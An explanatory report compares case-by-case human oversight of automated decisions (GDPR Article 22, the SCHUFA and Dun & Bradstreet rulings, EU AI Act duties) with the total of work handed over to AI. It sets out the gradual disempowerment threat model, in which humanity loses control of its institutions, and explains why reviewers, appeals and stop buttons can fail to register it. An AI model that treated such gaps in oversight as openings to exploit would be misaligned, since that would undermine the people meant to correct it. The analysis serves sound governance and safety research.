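# Oversight of single AI decisions and oversight of the total handed over to AI

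## What human oversight examines, and what gradual loss of control consists of

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) covers the arrangements through which people check, approve, correct or stop what AI does. Laws that require it are mostly meant to protect the person affected by a single decision or to monitor a single AI product. AI safety researchers have described a different danger, which they call gradual disempowerment or gradual loss of control. Companies, agencies and governments hand work and decisions to AI bit by bit, each time for a sensible reason, until people can no longer steer the institutions they depend on. Whether checking decisions one at a time reduces this danger is an open question in AI governance.

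### One office, two questions

New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development, which pays the country's welfare benefits, makes millions of decisions a year, according to a notice to claimants from its benefits service (Work and Income, *Modernising our processes*, 2026). Software has taken over more of these decisions in stages. The ministry's leadership approved an internal standard for automated decisions in 2022, and from July 2023 a narrow legal provision covered the automatic treatment of some child support payments. The ministry automated much more than that provision covered. According to a briefing to the minister that the ministry later released (Ministry of Social Development, 2025), 33 processes used automated decisions. In May 2026 Parliament passed an amendment act under urgency. The ministry may now approve an automated system to "make any decision, exercise any power" under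 the provisions that the act specifies, according to the bill's disclosure statement (Ministry of Social Development, *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill*, 2026).

The Ministry of Social Development says that its software follows set rules and is not generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. *About MSD's Automated Decision-Making Standard* defines automated decisions more broadly, as those with "no substantial human involvement", whether the process uses fixed business rules or patterns that machine learning finds in data. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions provides an example of the advice stage. In a written answer to Parliament, *Social Security Benefits* (Western, 2026), a minister described AI as helping staff so that they "can get more decisions right first time", though the department also automates some decisions outright.

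Suppose the New Zealand software suspends a payment because a claimant did not answer a review letter in time. The claimant can ask for a review of that decision, and Work and Income promises that a person will conduct it, case by case. The reviewer can find out whether the letter arrived and whether the claimant had a good reason for the delay, and restore the payment.

Individual claimants' files don't show how much of the office's judgment is still human. Somebody would have to count the decisions that software makes, track that count over the years and find out what the staff could still do without the software. The Ministry of Social Development's *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system* estimates that granting a single benefit by hand, the Winter Energy Payment, would take about 600 full-time staff eight weeks, because more than 900,000 people receive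 it. Even if every automatic grant is correct, that estimate matters for reversibility, meaning whether people could in practice take back a delegated function.

The political debate over the law mixed the two questions. Scott Simpson, who introduced the bill, promised that "human judgement will remain where it is needed", according to 1News, *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026). Ricardo Menéndez March of the Greens called it a "carte blanche expansion" of the ministry's powers, a complaint more about scope than about any one decision. The Privacy Commissioner's office supported the broader safeguards in the bill but remained worried about the general power to automate. In *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives*, CCS Disability Action objects that the ministry itself draws the line between simple and complex decisions, and can rewrite its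 standard without going to Parliament.

The ministry replies that stronger safeguards make up for the wider power. They include notice to the claimant, a channel for appeal and a check for bias before a process goes live. These protect claimants, but each applies to one decision or one process, so they do little for critics who worry about how many processes there will be.

### The terms

Delegation means letting AI make decisions or do tasks that people used to handle, regardless of who formally signs off. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) defines it slightly more narrowly, as adopting an AI's output in a consequential decision with little independent checking, little comparison with alternatives or little thought. Under that definition, asking a chatbot for background is not delegation, but acting on its answer may be.

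A societal function is a lasting job that a society needs done, such as paying benefits, granting credit or drafting law. The delegated share of a function is the proportion of its decisions that AI output settles in practice. This includes decisions that staff rubber-stamp, meaning that they approve the AI's recommendation without judging it. Suppose an office handles 1,000 claims a month. AI software settles 400 alone, and staff sign the other 600 after reading its recommendations, but rubber-stamp 500 of them. The office's records would show 40 per cent automation, but the delegated share is 90 per cent because AI output settles 900 of the claims.

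A caseworker who reads the file and reaches the same answer as the software has made a decision, so agreement alone does not prove rubber-stamping. Measuring the share requires knowing how staff reach their answers, and a signature is poor evidence of that. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people received a model's score before deciding. They anchored on the score, their accuracy did not improve, and in some conditions the racial disparity in their decisions widened. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues more generally that a person can stay responsible for the final decision while the software shifts their attention and confidence. Nobody knows well how common this is outside experiments. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno concede that most studies of the public's use of AI advice record intentions, willingness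 or self-reported use, and few observe what people did with the advice.

Aggregate delegation is how much people have delegated to AI, within one function or across many, and how that amount is changing. A count of processes, like the ministry's 33, measures it only roughly, because a process that pays 900,000 people counts the same as one that affects a few hundred.

The unit of oversight is whatever a reviewer examines and judges, such as a decision, an AI product, a company or a whole function. Decision-level review examines single decisions, and includes both approval beforehand and appeal afterwards. Aggregate oversight examines the total handed over to AI. It differs from what engineers call "human over the loop", in which a person sets an AI's objectives and reviews its overall performance instead of approving each output. That person may review a million decisions together, but only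 to judge how well one product works, and an office can keep handing more of its judgment to a product that works very well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that a person reviewing overall performance sees harm to individuals late. Aggregate oversight would have the same weakness, so it could not replace a claimant's appeal.

This report uses "aggregate" where some writers use "system-level", which is ambiguous. In EU law an "AI system" is a single product, so system-level oversight could mean testing one piece of software. Writers on gradual disempowerment use "societal systems" to mean the economy or the state. Both senses appeared in the New Zealand debate. The act refers to an "automated electronic system", while Simpson promised "a system people can trust", meaning welfare as a whole.

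### The gradual disempowerment thesis

The thesis took its present form in January 2025, when Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper starts from the observation that the economy, culture and the state currently produce outcomes that broadly satisfy human preferences, though nothing guarantees that they will continue to. Two kinds of human control keep them roughly aligned with those preferences.

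Explicit control is what people do to steer institutions, such as voting and choosing what to buy. Implicit control comes from those institutions' need for human labour and thought. A government funded by taxes on wages needs people who are able and willing to work. A benefits office staffed by caseworkers needs them to carry out its rules, which puts some limit on what the rules can be. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit control is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

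AI then becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in most kinds of work. Decision-makers come under pressure to use it, and those who hold out lose ground to those who adopt it. As institutions need less human work, implicit control weakens directly and explicit control weakens indirectly. A state that gets its revenue from taxing AI profits has little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented, and households without wages have less to spend and so less influence as consumers. Institutions also already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff did.

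Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people notice the problem, they may struggle to use one institution to repair another, because the pressures on one spread to the others. Voters could demand laws that protect human jobs, for example, but companies that profit from replacing people have a reason to influence policy and public opinion, and growing wealth to do it with. If they succeed, they become richer and can push harder. AI could also give states more influence over culture, which would make it harder for citizens to organise. At the end of this process, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes in any meaningful way, and Kulveit and colleagues consider human extinction a plausible result.

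Humanity could lose control of its future even if every AI faithfully followed the goals of the group operating it. The podcast 80,000 Hours presented this claim as slightly counterintuitive in an interview with David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper. Past regimes seized property and committed genocide without AI. But according to the paper, they depended on people and tended to collapse when they failed to meet basic human needs. A state that could run without its population would lack that limit.

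Others made similar arguments earlier. Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) described a society that hands more and more over to machines that pursue measurable targets, until people can no longer correct course. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's taxonomy of society-wide AI risks (2023) included harms for which no single actor is responsible. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasted a sudden, decisive catastrophe with one that accumulates from smaller disruptions.

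All of this describes a possible future, not a measured outcome. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in *Position*, a paper labelled as an argument, and they call for attempts to estimate how far disempowerment has gone. The starting point is also open to dispute. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the framework assumes today's institutions serve people well enough for corrective feedback to work. If they don't, there is less to lose, and proposals that rely on such feedback need to be reconsidered.

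Loss of control also requires more than delegating a large share of decisions to AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between the transfer of authority to AI, the erosion of human agency, and the loss of any realistic way back. People who have delegated a great deal may still have effective rights to decide, replacements for the AI, and institutions able to revise the arrangement, so each step needs its own evidence. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a mechanism for the last step, in which delegation erodes human skill and people without the skill cannot contest what AI decides. That is plausible for a benefits office whose experienced assessors have left, but Sahoo's claim is a hypothesis about a future society, reached by reasoning.

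Evidence about individual users does not settle whether people are gradually losing control either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use large language models, looks for conversations that risk leaving users with distorted beliefs or with value judgments that are not authentically theirs. It also describes how such effects could contribute to a wider loss of control. If teams of humans and AI outcompete people working alone, and what the teams produce drifts from those people's values, then important work drifts from those values too. The study treats the disempowerment described by Kulveit and colleagues as more permanent, structural and pervasive than the effects it looks for in conversations.

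### Why every step can pass

Each delegation to AI can pass its own review even though together they change who is in control. This can happen without any errors, so it goes beyond the familiar worry that small errors add up. Suppose each piece of software an office adopts is lawful, fair and more accurate than the staff it replaces. A reviewer who compares the software with the staff will correctly approve it every time. But whether people still run the office depends on all the approvals taken together, which the reviewer's comparison leaves out.

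Checking that each step can be reversed would not necessarily keep the whole process reversible. For example, an office might have 1,000 staff and 20 processes, each of which takes 50 people to run by hand. The office automates one process at a time and lets the 50 people go. Before each step, a reviewer asks whether the office could still find 50 people for that process if the software failed. The answer is yes every time, since 50 staff remain even after the nineteenth step. But taking back all nineteen processes would need 950 people, so the office can no longer do without its software, even though the reviewer was right at each step.

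Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), who showed that "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, can leave society worse off even when the algorithm makes each of them more accurate. This shows that approving each choice on its merits does not guarantee a good overall outcome. It does not prove the disempowerment thesis, because the loss is one of welfare rather than control.

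Oversight can fail to register the total handed over to AI, fail to limit it, or both. A review registers the total if it produces information that shows how much has passed to AI and whether that amount is rising or falling. It limits the total if it gives someone the power to stop or reverse further delegation because of the amount already handed over or the trend. New Zealand's appeals might register something if the ministry pooled them, since a thousand complaints about one rule would reveal a faulty process. They would still reveal almost nothing about uncontested decisions, which make up most of a well-functioning delegation. Nor does a successful appeal limit the total, since it changes one claimant's payment and leaves the process running.

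Measuring the total handed over to AI and limiting it can each happen without the other. A requirement that a person judge every claim would limit delegation even if nobody measured the total, as long as the person actually judged each one. A government can also set a figure for the total without intending to limit it. The United Arab Emirates plans to move 50 per cent of its government sectors and services within two years to agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out series of actions without human intervention. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, ministers' performance will be judged partly on how quickly they adopt it.

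## A right against one automated decision: Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data and has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has serious consequences for them. It applies to both companies and public offices, and covers software that follows fixed rules as well as AI. In an ordinary appeal, a person objects after an automated decision has been made. Article 22 instead prohibits such decisions, with listed exceptions, so on paper it could limit how much decision-making is handed over to machines as well as correct mistakes.

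### How the right works

The right belongs to the "data subject", the person the data describe, so a company that is refused credit by a bank's software doesn't have it. The duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Article 22 applies only if automated processing alone produced a decision about the person, and that decision has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them.

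Software that suspends a benefit before any caseworker has seen the file clearly decides alone. Cases in which a person signs the decision are harder. Baum and Laux (2026) report in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that lawyers widely read "solely" to mean that a decision falls outside Article 22 only if a human contribution was necessary for it. They compare the person who makes that contribution to a gate, because the process cannot continue without them. They compare someone who can change the result, but whose inaction lets the process run, to a switch, and argue that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires this second type of oversight. Under their definitions a compulsory sign-off is a gate "however routine", so a test of whether the person was causally necessary cannot distinguish judgment from rubber-stamping.

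Guidelines that EU data protection authorities revised in 2018 require human review to be more than a token gesture, so the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, goes further. It recommends presuming that a process is automated where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, adopted in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the rating. The EDPS presents the recommendation as practical advice and says it is not interpreting the law, so ignoring the presumption does not in itself breach Article 22.

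The GDPR does not define a "similarly significant" effect, but its preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Software that sorts a benefits office's post or chooses which files staff open first will often fall below the threshold, because each sorting decision has little effect on anyone. An office can therefore hand a lot of this work to software without triggering Article 22.

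Above the threshold, a controller may automate a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, must meet further conditions. A controller that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) requires the same three rights in any national law that authorises automated decisions. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) establishes that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which a controller can breach even if nobody complains.

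That last point is the best argument that Article 22 limits aggregate delegation. A regulator that enforced the prohibition strictly would restrain automation across whole industries without having to count automated decisions. But none of the exceptions depends on how much the controller has already automated. A parliament can authorise an entire class of decisions in one law, and a million customers can each consent separately. A controller can also avoid Article 22 altogether by giving a person a real but small part in each decision.

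### SCHUFA: when a score is already the decision

Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) pointed out that this case gave the CJEU its first chance to interpret Article 22, more than five years after the GDPR began to apply. SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, assigns each person to a group with comparable characteristics and uses the group's past behaviour to predict how likely that person is to repay a loan. After SCHUFA sent a lender unfavourable information about a woman the judgment calls OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong.

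SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms. It treated the inputs and their weights as trade secrets, and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to intervene. OQ took the commissioner to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

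The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse consumers a loan in almost all cases when their score is insufficient. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because banks generally don't have the information. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless an exception applied. The Wiesbaden court still had to decide whether German law supplied one, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) noted. It had already expressed serious doubts, because the German provision regulated how companies use scores, not how agencies produce them.

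The judgment brings the law closer to the idea of a delegated share. If the score settles the outcome in practice, the score is the decision, even if a bank employee signs every refusal. To decide whether a single decision was automated, the courts therefore needed evidence about many applicants, which is unusual for an individual right. OQ's file could show that she had a poor score and that a lender refused her, but not that poor scores almost always lead to refusal.

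The Wiesbaden court made a single finding, which concerns only applicants with insufficient scores. Bank staff may still use their own discretion on everyone else. The finding therefore doesn't show what share of lending decisions the scores determine, and the judgment does not require SCHUFA or the banks to produce that figure.

### Dun & Bradstreet: what the person must be told

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic involved in the assessment, and the agency went to court, relying on trade secrecy. It lost in 2019, but Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already disclosed enough. CK then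 asked Vienna's administrative court to enforce the ruling.

That court found clear signs that the explanation was false. The information CK had received showed very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had led to the opposite conclusion. A court-appointed expert proposed that the agency disclose her data, the formula, the value it gave to each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the disclosed information.

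The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) gave CK a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people could not use them. The explanation is meant to let the person decide whether to contest the result and on what grounds. A controller that believes the information contains a trade secret must turn to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

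This helps claimants considerably, because it is hard to contest a decision without knowing how the controller reached it. It shows much less about the total handed over to AI. Even a clear explanation of CK's score would not show how many phone contracts depend on such scores, or whether the operator employs anyone who could assess a customer without them. The expert's list of other people's scores came closest to a record of the agency's wider practice, but its purpose was to verify one score.

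### The EU's proposed amendment and the UK's replacement

Article 22 still has its original wording. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Several EU governments also wanted to keep the prohibition. A compromise text from April 2026 preserves it, according to the text's explanatory note (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, 2026). A joint draft report by two European Parliament committees also largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026).

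The April compromise does make one change that matters for the total handed over to AI, to the exception for decisions that are "necessary" for a contract. On a strict reading, automation is unnecessary whenever a person could make the decision. Since people used to make most of the decisions that companies now automate, this reading would rule out a great deal of delegation. The compromise adds an explanatory passage that rejects this reading, so a company could rely on the exception even if its staff could make the decisions themselves.

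The April text was a working draft. The governments agreed on their negotiating position only in October, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations between the Council, the Parliament and the Commission had not begun by 23 November. Michael McGrath, the responsible commissioner, hoped the Parliament would settle its position in the first quarter of 2027. Duball's *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* also quotes a parliamentary adviser who expects the Parliament's negotiations to run past February.

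The UK inherited the GDPR when it left the EU and has since gone further than the April compromise would. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with four new articles. An organisation may now automate most significant decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions, but it must still tell people about these decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter rules remain for decisions that use sensitive data. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful.

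A person refused by a lender's software has similar remedies in the EU and the UK. But the UK has removed most of the default prohibition, which might have slowed delegation, and kept the safeguards for individual decisions. The ministerial power could also make trends harder to measure. If a regulation reclassified a light check as meaningful involvement, the official number of automated decisions would fall even though nobody had changed how they worked.

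### Who holds the records

When people use the rights related to Article 22, they generate records such as a request for human intervention, the reviewer's answer, an explanation, and perhaps a complaint and a judgment. The controller holds most of these records. Each affected person has their own correspondence, and data protection authorities and courts have files on the disputes that reach them. Decisions that nobody contests remain in the controller's databases.

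Other parts of the GDPR require more general paperwork, but none of it has to state how many decisions software makes. Under Article 30, controllers keep a register of their processing activities that lists purposes, types of data and categories of people. Article 35 requires an impact assessment before high-risk processing starts, but this covers one processing operation or a set of similar ones, not everything a company has automated.

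Data protection authorities are the obvious bodies to count how many decisions are handed over to software in total. They can demand any information from a controller that they need for their tasks, so an authority could in principle ask every large lender in its country how many applications its software decides, but no provision requires it to ask. The authority could also ban a controller's processing, but only for a breach of data protection law. A high or rising share of automated decisions is not a breach if each decision fits an exception.

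People can also pool what they learn from their individual requests for data. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that Uber drivers have used access requests under the GDPR to defend their rights at work. If enough drivers compare answers, they may discover how a platform treats them as a group. The results depend on who asks and what the company discloses, so this method is better suited to exposing a practice than to estimating the share of decisions that are automated. It may also become harder to use. Turki describes a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the Digital Omnibus would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. The campaign group Liberties also expects the proposed changes to the access rules to make it harder for people to get their data from companies.

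### Why counting appeals would not measure delegation

Suppose somebody did collect all the appeals. In an example with invented numbers, an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year. People get 4 per cent of their decisions wrong and AI gets 1 per cent wrong. Claimants successfully appeal a quarter of the errors, whether a person or AI made them.

At a delegated share of 10 per cent, people make 90,000 decisions and 3,600 errors, while AI makes 10,000 decisions and 100 errors. A quarter of these 3,700 errors lead to successful appeals, which makes 925. At 95 per cent, people make 200 errors and AI makes 950, so there are about 288 successful appeals. The number of successful appeals has fallen by more than two-thirds even though the agency has handed over almost all its decisions, and this fall would reassure a minister who treated appeals as a warning signal.

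The fall in successful appeals is good for claimants, who suffer fewer errors, but it happens only if AI is more accurate than staff. If AI is equally accurate, the number of successful appeals stays the same at every level of delegation, and if AI is less accurate, the number rises.

| Delegated share | Successful appeals if AI errs in 1% of cases | If AI errs in 4% | If AI errs in 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
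| 10% | 925 | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| 50% | 625 | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| 95% | 288 | 1,000 | 1,475 |

Appeals in the last column rise as the agency delegates more, and the rise might prompt an inquiry, but appeals measure error rather than delegation. An office that delegated nothing could produce 1,475 successful appeals if its staff were badly trained, or 288 if they were excellent. The total also changes when people become better at appealing. If clearer explanations of the kind CK won helped claimants overturn half of all errors instead of a quarter, successful appeals at a 95 per cent share would double to 575 with no change in the share.

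Appeals would be more informative if the agency recorded whether AI or a member of staff made each overturned decision. If AI erred in 1 per cent of its cases, it would account for about 3 per cent of successful appeals when it made 10 per cent of decisions, and about 83 per cent when it made 95 per cent. This figure would rise with the delegated share but understate it, because AI errs less often than staff in this example. It would understate the share further if the agency attributed rubber-stamped decisions to the staff who signed them. Correcting the figure would require sampling all decisions, including those nobody appealed, and establishing how the agency reached each one. That sample would be enough to estimate the delegated share without using the appeals.

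## Duties attached to an AI system or model: the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI roughly as older EU laws regulate machinery. It places duties on the company that supplies a product (the "provider") and on the organisation that uses it (the "deployer"). *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) calls the AI system the Act's "main regulatory unit". The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores borrowers or helps decide who receives public benefits. Separate duties cover general-purpose models, on which companies build many different products.

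The Act sometimes deals with single decisions. Police, for example, need authorisation for certain searches that identify a suspect from recorded footage. But it usually covers a whole system, such as software that refuses thousands of applicants, rather than the refusal of a single applicant, which Article 22 of the GDPR covers. This brings the Act closer to aggregate oversight, although the European Commission still explains the law through individuals. Its *AI Act* overview says it may be hard to tell whether someone "has been unfairly disadvantaged" in a hiring decision or a benefit application.

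A societal function can pass to AI through many separate products. Suppose a national benefits agency adopts twelve AI systems between 2028 and 2034, and each complies with the Act. Caseworkers settle nearly all claims in 2028, but the software settles nine in ten by 2034. The Act would require a lot of paperwork, but it is unclear whether any of it would reveal this shift from caseworkers to software.

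The agency could not yet test this, because most of the high-risk rules do not yet apply. An amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them in July 2026. Its preamble (European Union, 2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for uses such as recruitment, credit and benefits now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into products regulated by other EU safety laws apply from 2 August 2028. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026.

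### What an overseer must be able to do

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. An overseer must be able to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
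- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or override its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

The EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though there are exemptions for police and border control. An AI system can therefore settle thousands of claims a day without a person looking at any of them, provided that somebody could step in.

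Baum and Laux compare this kind of overseer to a switch and distinguish three times at which the overseer can act. The overseer can watch decisions as they happen and intervene at once, review logs later and correct how the system handles future cases, or set limits before the system runs. They describe setting limits beforehand as asking whether "the space of permissible decisions [is] adequately constrained", and think this may still work for AI agents that act too fast for anyone to check.

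Such an overseer arguably protects claimants better than someone who approves every case. Suppose software decides 10,000 claims a day and gets one in 500 wrong because of a faulty rule about part-time work. A caseworker who approves 40 claims a day sees this error about once every 12 or 13 working days, and may think it is a one-off. Someone who monitors all the decisions has about 20 examples a day, enough to notice what they have in common, and can halt the software before it makes more. Approving every claim would also take 250 caseworkers, all working quickly.

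The power to stop the software is less useful if the agency cannot work without it. Article 14 requires that the system can come to a halt "in a safe state", but not that the agency can pay people in the meantime. In 2028 experienced caseworkers could take over for a few weeks. By 2034 a halt might leave most claimants without money, so an overseer with full legal authority to stop the software would have a good reason not to.

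No single overseer has to consider the twelve systems together, either. Each could truthfully report that their own system works well and that they can override it. The limits the agency sets in advance could include a ceiling on the share of claims that software may settle. Article 14 allows such a ceiling but does not require one, since the article's purpose is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

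### Whether reviewers catch errors

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 policies on such oversight. Green concluded that people are largely unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look more legitimate than they are. He proposed requiring agencies to produce evidence that their oversight works, and to obtain public approval, before they adopt an algorithm.

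Experiments since then give more reason to doubt that reviewers catch errors. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025) reports one that the Commission's research centre ran with about 1,400 professionals in recruitment and banking in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI that discriminated or from one programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

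In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose between job candidates with or without advice from a simulated AI. Without advice, or with advice that showed no racial preference, participants selected candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI's advice favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90 per cent of cases.

Even people with expertise and training can rely too much on AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups and gave them six written cases to diagnose. One group could consult ordinary chatbot recommendations, and the other could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored about 85 per cent on average and the second about 73 per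 cent. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, so the trial shows that the training was not enough, but not whether it helped. The Act requires less than this. Since the 2026 amendments, organisations must support their staff's "AI literacy" but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

These participants considered one case at a time with AI advice in front of them, so the results count most heavily against case-by-case approval. They also help the argument for overseers who monitor the whole flow and can stop it. But Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh showed in 1993 that people who monitored consistently reliable automation detected fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. If the same holds in a benefits office, overseers will become less alert as the software improves. There is much less evidence on how well an overseer with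 a good dashboard and a stop button would do there.

Better reviewers would not necessarily slow delegation to AI. If an agency's overseers caught every error in its first eleven systems, the agency would have a stronger case for buying a twelfth.

### Whether reviewers keep their skill

A reviewer needs to know what a good decision looks like, and people mostly learn this by making decisions. A colonoscopy study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) suggests that even experienced specialists can lose some of this ability quickly. Four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, then carried out some examinations with it and some without. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

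Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the decline. But the study was observational, and differences in the patients or in the doctors' workload could account for part of the decline. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect would grow or whether the doctors would recover with practice.

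People who learn a task with AI may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar code library with or without an AI assistant. The AI group averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, and the other group averaged 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations learned more than those who only had it write the code.

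Baum and Laux distinguish between people who form a judgment separately from an AI and people who think "through" it, who could not have reached the same judgment without it. In breast cancer screening, for example, an AI may flag abnormalities while a radiologist examines the image and forms a separate judgment. A person can move from the first arrangement to the second without any change in their job title or legal powers. They would then be poor at checking the AI independently or taking over its work.

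The Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, but it doesn't set out how an organisation should maintain that competence. The benefits agency could meet the requirement in 2028 by appointing its best caseworkers. By 2034 some would have retired, and their successors might never have assessed a claim by hand. Each of the twelve systems takes away some of the work that would have trained future overseers, so the loss of competence depends on the total delegated. An inspector checking one system's overseer would see only whether that person was competent at the time of the inspection.

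### What deployers record

Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets out the deployer's duties. Besides assigning overseers, deployers must monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and inform people when it makes or assists in decisions about them. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and notify the authorities. This last duty limits delegation, but it depends on the risk from a single system, so a high share of automated claims would not trigger it.

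The benefits agency could use the logs to count the claims each of its twelve systems had handled and add up the counts. To measure its delegated share, it would also need to know how many claims caseworkers settled themselves and how often they rubber-stamped a recommendation. Neither has to be in the logs. Unless another law requires longer storage, the agency could also delete older logs, and those left would not be enough to show a trend over six years.

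Article 26's rules on biometric identification from recorded material come closest to requiring a report on the total handed over to AI. Deployers must submit annual reports on their use of such systems, and one report may cover several deployments. Authorities could compare these reports over time to see whether use was growing, but the text does not specify which figures the reports must contain. There is no comparable requirement for hiring, credit or benefits.

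Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to score borrowers or price life and health insurance. They must describe the process in which they will use the system, how often they intend to use it, whom it may affect, and how people will oversee it. They then send the results to the national market surveillance authority, the body that polices products on sale.

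An official who read all twelve of the benefits agency's assessments could add up the intended frequencies and see that AI was going to handle millions of claims. But the assessments need not state how many claims people would still decide, or whether the agency could return the work to people. A deployer may rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases, so the twelfth might add very little new analysis. The deployer updates an assessment when it considers that something has changed.

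*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum, so member states can require stricter scrutiny of public bodies before they deploy AI. On that reading, a government could add a question about the agency's other AI systems and its remaining staff. The paper also argues that the duties on providers are fully harmonised, which leaves states much less room to add to them.

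The Act also creates an EU-wide database. *Article 49* requires providers to register most high-risk systems there before putting them on the market, and public authorities to register their use of them. Entries on policing and migration go into a section closed to the public, and systems for critical infrastructure are registered nationally. Under *Article 71*, the other entries in the database will be public and machine-readable, so researchers could track how many systems each agency registers.

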